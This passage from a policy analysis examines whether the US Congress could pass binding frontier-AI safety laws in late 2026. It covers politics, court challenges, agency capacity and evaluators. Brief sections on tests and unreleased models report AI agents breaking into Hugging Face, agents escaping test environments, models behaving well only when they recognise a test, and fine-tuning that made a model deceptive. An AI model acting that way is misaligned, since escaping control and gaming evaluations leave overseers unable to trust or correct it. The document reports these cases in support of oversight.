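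The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If he does neither while Congress is in session, it becomes law without his signature. Trump could therefore let a bill he had criticised become law without endorsing it. If Congress has adjourned and prevented the bill's return, it does not become law unless he signs it.

### What happens to the bills of 2026?

Every pending bill expires when the current Congress ends on 3 January. A sponsor can introduce the same text again, but it gets a new number and any committee that approved it must vote again. The SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts would lose little progress because they were introduced only days ago.

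Until January, Republicans control both chambers. They have 53 senators, so even if united they would need seven Democrats to end debate. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told Everett and Gold in September that an AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably in the weeks after them. He was promoting a narrower bill that would require a "kill switch" for AI, which companies, not the government, would control.

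Because of the election, Republicans who want to override state laws would get better terms now than in January, while Democrats who want strict federal standards have a reason to wait the few weeks until then. A December deal would therefore have to offer Democrats something they doubt they could get past a veto next year.

### What the president and congressional leaders have said

Trump has been the bluntest opponent. In mid-September he called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and said the government already had "tremendous" power over AI companies, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). But he doesn't oppose all AI legislation. In March his administration asked Congress to override state AI laws, which he cannot override alone.

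Mike Johnson, the outgoing Republican speaker, said of AI companies that "they can self-police, they can self-regulate", and warned that a moratorium on development would make America lose its lead over China. None of the main bills would impose a general moratorium, so that warning applies mostly to proposals such as Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence.

Hakeem Jeffries, whom Democrats have chosen as the next speaker, cited Lori Trahan's work on the FRONTIER Act as an example of what his party was doing on AI. This is a good sign for her bill, but he did not promise it a vote.

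Maria Cantwell is next in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. She opposes a light-touch approach and opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak. In September, Roll Call quoted her calling for strong federal standards with "independent testing and real safeguards". Her own plan followed in October and requires an independent audit before release.

The Senate's Republican leaders were doubtful even before they lost their majority. John Thune thought his bill with Amy Klobuchar was the "right approach" but wondered whether it would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, saw no solution ready for a vote.

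Another problem for Democrats is that most of their bills depend on the Commerce Department. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that on 23 November Jeffries promised to investigate what he called a "corrupt abuse of power" by the department and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, in connection with the chipmaker Nvidia. Democrats may hesitate to let the same secretary halt a company's research or approve its products. A bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model's shutdown. But moving the power to another department would not help much, because Trump appoints the heads of all of them.

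### Could the annual defence bill carry frontier safety rules?

Congress passes a defence authorisation bill every year, and members often attach unrelated measures to it because few colleagues want to vote against it. The December text of the 2027 bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has separate divisions for a water resources act and a forestry act. Members could attach a frontier safety law in the same way.

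However, none of the main frontier safety bills has a division of its own in that text. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). The FRONTIER Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill were pending by then, but the SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts came too late for either version. Senators did try to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). An exemption might make it easier for rival companies to cooperate on safety, but it would not require them to do anything.

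The next defence bill will probably not be ready until late 2027. Government funding bills may offer an earlier opportunity, since Congress can attach conditions to spending or give CAISI more money.

A must-pass bill is politically harder to veto, but a president can still veto it. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the defence bill, partly because Congress had refused to repeal a law that protects online platforms from many lawsuits. Both chambers overrode him within ten days. Many Republicans defied him over military pay and weapons, and they might do so again if a defence bill contained AI rules they could tolerate.

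Budget reconciliation avoids the filibuster, but it works only for measures that change spending or taxes. Republicans used it in 2025 for the bill that at first contained a moratorium on state AI laws. Democrats could use reconciliation to fund government testers or perhaps tax large training runs. A duty to follow a safety framework would almost certainly not qualify, because its effect on the budget is incidental.

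### Did public alarm change the votes?

The warnings about AI in September 2026 convinced a few influential senators but did not make AI regulation a priority for the Republican Party. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic largely prompted the talks between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar, according to the Semafor report that LaCasse cited. But Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch on 15 September, several of them told Roll Call.

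The evidence from the election is similarly mixed. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, reports an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The figure combines two subjects, so it cannot show how many voters feared a catastrophe and how many disliked a data centre near their home. A senator also can't tell from it which law these voters want.

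Other evidence suggests that everyday concerns mattered more. Gage counts 41 local ballot measures on data centres, 40 of which went against the industry. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale dated 17 November, lists job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots as the AI issues on which candidates of both parties campaigned. The Seoul commitments cover none of these issues. Congress could respond to voters by regulating data centres and chatbots and leave frontier safety for later.

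WilmerHale nevertheless expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, and predicts hearings and subpoenas about how companies test models before release and monitor them afterwards. Such hearings could make legislation easier to pass by revealing test results that companies have kept private. The firm also advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that they match what the companies tell Congress and regulators. Companies that follow this advice may promise less, which would strengthen the case for setting their duties by law.

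### Campaign money and company positions

Groups that favour AI safety rules or oppose the industry on populist grounds outspent the industry's allies in the midterms. Gage, using federal filings as of 6 November, puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million, with $44.4 million from safety and populist groups and $27.9 million from the industry side. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

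The main industry network, Leading the Future, wants one federal law to replace state rules. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. These donations alone are more than twice what the industry side had reported spending on races, so the network may still have a lot of money to spend against members of Congress who vote for strict rules.

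It lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it entered, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), an analysis in the newsletter Transformer. By contrast, two populist groups opposed eleven candidates, and all eleven lost, by Gage's count. The advertisements can't be credited with all of these defeats, because many candidates lose in a landslide regardless of spending. But members of Congress may conclude that opposing the AI industry is safer than they had thought.

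The largest developers no longer oppose federal rules in principle. OpenAI has asked for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do, which fits fairly well with Cantwell's plan. Anthropic's draft bill would give the government a much narrower power over releases than Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. So the companies could publicly support a federal law while lobbying against the clauses that would bind them most.

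### Which trades could produce a majority?

At least five Republicans whose terms run beyond January have sponsored or negotiated an AI safety measure: Thune, Cruz, Kennedy, Josh Hawley and Todd Young. Four of them would be enough to end debate, but they have supported very different measures, from Young's voluntary testing standards to Hawley's mandatory federal tests.

| Possible trade | Who might support it | Who has objected, or what stands in the way |
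| --- | --- | --- |
| Override state laws in return for mandatory audits or testing | Cruz, the White House, and companies that want a single rule | The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft; Cantwell rejects preemption with a weak federal standard |
| Let the government block models, but only over a few catastrophic risks | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Cantwell wanted government scientists to do the testing; Trump said existing powers were enough |
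| Require federal tests without setting a pass mark | Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | The Commerce Committee has had their bill since September 2025 |
| Require a kill switch | Kennedy, Lieu and Moran | Kennedy wants companies to control it, while Lieu and Moran would let the government order a shutdown |
| Turn the White House accord into law | Republicans who want industry to write the rules | A coalition including Public Citizen wants the government, not companies, to set standards |

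Preemption in return for mandatory testing is the most important of these trades, because it offers Trump something he has asked for. It also has the clearest drawback. Each Democratic senator who opposes the bill over preemption has to be replaced by a Republican, so losing ten Democrats would raise the number of Republicans needed from four to fourteen. The June draft's three-year freeze on state laws would probably have driven Democrats away. Roll Call reported that the draft's preemption clause was unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats.

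The late-2026 bills leave stronger state laws in place, which should keep Democrats united but gives Republicans less reason to join. A possible compromise is the one-to-one preemption that Bullock favours. Under it, a company might report an incident once, to the federal government, while states kept their power to set stricter rules on dangerous models. Cantwell could accept this without abandoning her stated position, but Cruz's complaints about differing state laws make his support less certain.

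Hawley's approach may be easier for Republicans to defend. He told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". A senator could vote for that without contradicting Trump's claim that the government is already doing enough. The drawback is that the tests would have no pass mark.

Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, suggested that companies first work out how to regulate themselves and that Congress could then "codify some of them". The White House accord is now an obvious candidate for codification. But Democrats would have to add risk thresholds and a duty to halt, which the accord lacks, and each addition could reduce Republican support.

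### Would Trump sign?

On 4 November Hashim predicted that Congress would pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with tough standards, mandatory testing and approval for the most powerful models. He argued that the defeat would make Republicans more willing to defy Trump, and that Trump might dismiss the advisers who had given him bad advice. He also expected AI companies to soften their opposition as they prepared for a possible Democratic president after 2028. He wrote that these changes, together with growing public concern, "could lead Trump to sign something that would have been unthinkable a year ago".

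The prediction about Congress is plausible, though a few months is very little time to settle the disputes over preemption, testing and penalties. The prediction about Trump is weaker because it depends on him changing his mind. On 3 December, a month after the election, his AI task force was still working through voluntary deadlines. But Trump has changed course before. In June, his administration cut off access to Anthropic's best models ten days after he signed an order disclaiming mandatory licensing.

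Congress looks unlikely to override a veto of a standalone AI bill. Democrats would need about 30 House Republicans, and only four (Jay Obernolte, Erin Houchin, Celeste Maloy and Nathaniel Moran) have backed frontier safety measures. They would also need a quarter of Senate Republicans. A strict bill is therefore more likely to become law if its sponsors attach it to a defence or funding bill, or if it preempts enough state AI law for Trump to call it a victory.

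## Would a binding law survive in court and work in practice?

A binding frontier safety law would probably survive in court if Congress drafted it carefully, although judges might strike down some duties to publish risk assessments. Putting the law into practice may be harder. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has no statute of its own and little money, and nobody has a test that can prove a model safe.

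### Can the government make companies publish their risks?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to silence companies or make them speak. A duty to publish a safety framework is compelled speech, so its chances in court depend on how strictly judges review it. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests.

| Test | When it applies | What the government must show |
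| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws pass |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | The duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not too burdensome; most laws pass |

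Courts used to apply *Zauderer* to most factual disclosures by businesses. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centres, because abortion is controversial. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has since used strict scrutiny to block two state laws on online services. One required social media companies to report on how they handle subjects such as hate speech. The other required reports on the risks that products pose to children, which the court said made businesses "opine on and mitigate" those risks. The second case is the more worrying precedent for AI safety. The reports in that case were confidential, so a court might block a federal AI law even if it kept developers' risk reports from the public.

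The first major ruling on an AI disclosure law was a partial victory for the state. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. But he applied *Central Hudson* instead of *Zauderer*, and he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win as the case developed. The company asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November to reverse him, and the court had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

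A broad ruling for xAI could endanger the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose group filed a brief supporting California, expects the state to win. He worries more that repeated requests for injunctions will lead courts to suspend and reinstate laws unpredictably. Not all free-speech advocates side with xAI; the Knight First Amendment Institute wants courts to apply a relaxed standard to laws that give users accurate information about commercial products.

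A climate case may be a better guide to frontier safety laws. The Ninth Circuit considered two California laws on 9 November, and Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) describes how it ruled differently on each. The state can require large companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions and those from the energy they buy. But it probably cannot require them to publish reports on climate-related financial risk, because these involve predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject. The ruling is preliminary, and both sides can still present more evidence at trial.

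Frontier safety bills require developers both to report facts and to judge risks. A report that an agent escaped from a test environment is a statement of fact, like an emissions figure. An assessment of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, and whether that risk is acceptable, looks more like the climate-risk reports. A developer could cite President Trump, who called the alarm about AI a "hoax", to show that the subject is politically contested. The government could reply that a developer is describing tests of its own product, whereas the climate reports required companies to guess about future laws and lawsuits.

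The court also suggested that California could have encouraged voluntary disclosure or regulated emissions directly. A developer could use the first suggestion to argue that the Seoul commitments make a disclosure law unnecessary, but the argument would be weak because eight of the twenty signatories still had no framework in late 2025. The second suggestion favours stricter bills, since a judge who accepts it should find it easier to uphold a rule against unsafe conduct than one that makes companies write about their risks. Transparency laws may therefore be more vulnerable in court than safety standards, even though they are the mildest option politically.

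Congress can reduce the legal risk by asking for facts, such as test results, incidents and the thresholds a company already uses. Sokhansanj and Arnold also advise legislators to connect disclosures to the product and to avoid imposing the government's view of a disputed question. California had submitted no evidence linking reports on suppliers' emissions to lower emissions, so Congress should hold hearings on how secrecy has hidden AI incidents. The law should also state that the remaining duties survive if a court strikes one down, because the Ninth Circuit left a lower court to decide whether the lawful half of California's emissions law could stand alone.

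### Is releasing a model a form of speech?

Developers could also argue that a model is itself speech, so banning its release is censorship. Daniel Bernstein made this argument about code in the 1990s, when he challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. Judges sided with him, but the case never produced a binding precedent. Later courts held that code can be both expressive and functional, and they have often upheld rules aimed at what the code does.

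In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers read and discuss, but not model weights, which nobody reads to learn another person's ideas. They also expect it to protect text people produce with a model. (Scher works at MIRI, which campaigns against superintelligence.) In *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment*, a lawyer for TechFreedom, an advocacy group more sceptical of regulation, argues that most current proposals on AI outputs would fail strict scrutiny, but the examples are bans on companion chatbots for minors and on expert advice, not frontier safety rules.

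No court has settled whether a binding law on frontier AI safety would survive a legal challenge. When xAI sued Colorado over its law on algorithmic discrimination, it called developing a model an "expressive act", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. The state agreed to pause enforcement, and its legislators replaced the law before a judge ruled on that claim.

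If models do count as speech, a licensing system like the one in Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act is a "prior restraint", meaning that the government must approve speech before anyone hears it. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts require:

1. clear standards for approving or refusing a licence
2. a prompt decision
3. access to a court
4. a burden on the government to justify a refusal

The fourth would be the hardest for a licensing agency to accept. Regulators of medicines and aircraft make the applicant prove that a product is safe. If officials instead had to prove that a model was dangerous, they would probably have to approve many models with inconclusive test results.

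A developer may not get all four safeguards, because courts demand less of laws that are neutral about what a speaker communicates. A test of whether a model can escape its developer's control should count as neutral, but a test of whether it will write instructions for a biological weapon may not. For the second kind, Mark and Scher rely on a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government ban even training terrorist groups in the law, without proof that an attack was imminent. They think biological weapons fit this precedent well and that some judges may find loss of control too abstract. They wrote that in September 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and gave the government a much better example of loss of control to show a judge.

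A duty of care could also be challenged as too vague to be constitutional. xAI made that claim about key parts of Colorado's law, which imposed a duty of "reasonable care", according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The duty that senators discussed in September would invite the same claim. Congress could respond by specifying that developers satisfy the duty if they meet published standards.

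### How much discretion can Congress give an agency?

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that judges must decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, rather than accept an agency's reading just because it is reasonable. Under the related major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political significance. Mark and Scher therefore think the government needs a new statute to license AI models.

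The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic shows what can go wrong without a binding law. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, the department never explained which military-intelligence uses of the models it meant. Anthropic could also plausibly argue that an exemption for widely distributed software applied.

New bills could create the same problem by being vague about their most important powers. Transformer read the SAFE AI Act's brief clause on the pace of development as a power to ban fully automated AI research, but a judge could easily say that Congress would not have authorised such a ban in so few words. The July version of the FRONTIER Act is unclear about whether a developer must carry out the repairs its verifier recommends, and the agency could no longer count on courts to accept its interpretation. Congress could resolve both questions by adding an explicit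 sentence to each bill. It can still give an agency discretion, for example by directing it to define "near miss" by regulation, as long as the law limits that discretion.

A law could also be challenged for handing decisions to private auditors. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy programme in which a private company calculated the fees, because the federal regulator kept control. Senator Cantwell's plan for audits before release would therefore be more likely to survive a challenge if NIST could overrule the auditor.

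An agency can be slow to act even under a clear statute. According to Mark and Scher, getting approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act to send companies a new set of questions can take up to 208 days. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from this approval process and from some of the usual rulemaking steps. A narrower exemption that covers only updates to tests and reporting forms would be better, because public comment lets outsiders object when an agency drafts a weak rule.

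### What does the government owe a developer it blocks?

The Constitution forbids the federal government to take property without due process, so a company can normally expect notice, reasons and a hearing before a neutral decision-maker. How much process it gets depends on what it could lose, how likely officials are to make a mistake, and how urgent the public interest is. In an emergency, officials can act first and hold the hearing afterwards. The Supreme Court accepted this in a 1908 case about Chicago's seizure of poultry that the city considered rotten.

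A developer whose model is already on sale has more to lose than one still waiting for a licence. Mark and Scher advise Congress to state when a developer becomes entitled to approval, since that affects when due process applies. They consider the remaining risk small.

The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act are fairly well protected, because they expire and the developer can demand a quick hearing and appeal. The Anthropic letter, which arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, had far less protection. The department used what Rozenshtein calls an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately without public consultation.

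Informal pressure may be harder to challenge than an order, because a company that agrees to a request has no order to appeal. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says that OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request and reportedly got a "green light" for a full release by 8 July. The think tank wants any restriction on a model to come with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to override it. An override would be of limited use, because the Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress can reverse this kind of executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Making restrictions expire automatically would protect developers better.

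### Is CAISI ready for the work?

The Commerce Department created CAISI at its own discretion, and no statute requires the department to keep the centre or gives the centre power over developers. Congress allowed CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million in 2024, while Britain's AI Security Institute was spending about £66 million a year by 2025.

The bills would require much more. The June draft of the Great American AI Act included $100 million a year, ten times the 2024 sum, but it would also have required CAISI to supervise private verifiers. The SAFE AI Act would need enough government evaluators to station some at each company.

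Testers and resident evaluators would cost roughly $12 million a year, excluding computing power. This estimate assumes that five developers each release four major models a year and that a team of six needs a month to test each one. That is 120 person-months of work, or ten full-time testers. Six resident evaluators at each company would add thirty people, and each of the forty staff is assumed to cost $300,000 a year. Congress could easily afford this, but the whole 2024 budget would not have covered it.

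Hiring evaluators is the harder part, because most federal specialists cannot earn much more than $200,000 a year and AI companies pay far more for the same skills. A law could allow higher salaries and let people from industry work for the government for short periods, with limits on how soon evaluators may return to companies they have examined.

### Thresholds and tests that stop working

A threshold based on computing power becomes outdated as training methods improve. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability halves every year, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take an eighth of that in three years, and a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would no longer cover it. A small company might also train a model on the outputs of a larger one and gain some of its abilities cheaply. Mark and Scher expect better algorithms and chips to let developers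 work without huge data centres.

A fixed threshold can also cover too much, because harmless models will pass 10²⁶ operations as computing gets cheaper. An agency should therefore be able to both raise and lower the threshold, which the FRONTIER Act would not allow. It should also be able to cover a particular model based on what that model can do.

Capability tests measure what legislators care about, but a low score may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompts or gave the model too little time or too few tools. Criminals who get the model later may do better. A model that recognises a test may also behave well only during the test. The International AI Safety Report 2026 warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

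Test results also stop applying when a developer changes the model. Mark and Scher cite experiments in which training a model to write insecure code made it malicious and deceptive in unrelated conversations. If a law exempted small updates from testing, a change like this could go undetected.

Tests can still show that a model is dangerous, for example if it helps a novice build a weapon. Passing is weaker evidence that a model is safe, so Congress could require developers to keep monitoring a model after it passes and to give evaluators versions with the safeguards removed.

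### Models that never leave the company

Many rules apply only once a company offers a model to the public. California's training-data law, for example, covers systems "publicly available to Californians for use", according to the judge's opinion quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). Such a rule would let a developer use a powerful model for its own research for months without having to comply.

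This gap is serious because unreleased models can already do harm, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Better models also speed up research, so a company has a growing incentive to keep its best model to itself for a while. Requiring a licence for release but not for internal use would add to that incentive.

Legislators could close the gap by attaching duties to earlier events, such as the start of a large training run, a model's first use with internet access, or its first use in AI research. Such rules should be easier to defend under the First Amendment than a ban on release, since a company that runs an agent on its own servers is not publishing anything. But they would be harder to enforce because no customer would see a breach, so the government would need evaluators stationed at the company, whistleblowers, or automatic records of what the agents did.

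### Are there enough independent evaluators?

There are probably not yet enough qualified outside reviewers for a binding law to work in practice. METR has taken part in most of the outside reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. If one small group does so much of the work, an emergency at one company could delay another's audit. The main difficulty is expertise, because each review needs people who understand AI, security and weapons, and few organisations have all three. Five very large developers with an adequacy review every six months would need only ten reviews a year.

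A legal duty would create paying customers for new evaluators, which voluntary commitments have done only in part. But financial auditing shows the danger of auditors depending on their clients for income. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. In 2002 Congress responded by barring auditors from selling many other services to their audit clients and creating a public board to inspect audit firms. In 2023 that board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in nearly half the audits they examined, although they tend to choose risky ones. Someone would also have to inspect AI evaluators regularly, because a licence and a promise of independence would not be enough.

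An AI regulator could delegate most tests to developers, but it would need its own experts to repeat some of them, and developers would have to tell it about every important change to a model. Aviation shows the risks of delegation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft's design, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing gave an automatic flight-control system more power to push the nose down, and key FAA officials did not know about the change. The system contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

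### Is a weak law worse than a strong promise?

Some critics fear that a weak binding rule would be worse than a strong voluntary one. Companies might treat the legal minimum as all they owe the public, and politicians might consider the problem solved. Companies also have a reason to keep their more ambitious promises out of any document a prosecutor could enforce, as Anthropic did in California.

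A strong voluntary promise lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have already loosened theirs. Voluntary promises also don't cover companies that never make them. Even a modest law would require reports from every developer it covered and create an office with staff, legal powers and a record of past incidents.

That office could matter most after a disaster, because Congress could strengthen an existing AI regulator much faster than it could build one. Mark and Scher note that governments tend to regulate a technology only after a catastrophe, as the United States did when it created the FAA in response to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon.

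The critics are right about a weak law that bars states from doing more and gives an agency no way to raise the standard. Such a law could leave companies less bound than they are today, and correcting it might take years. A weak law that left states free to do more and let an agency update the rules would still be better than relying on promises alone, because companies could still make promises that went beyond the law.
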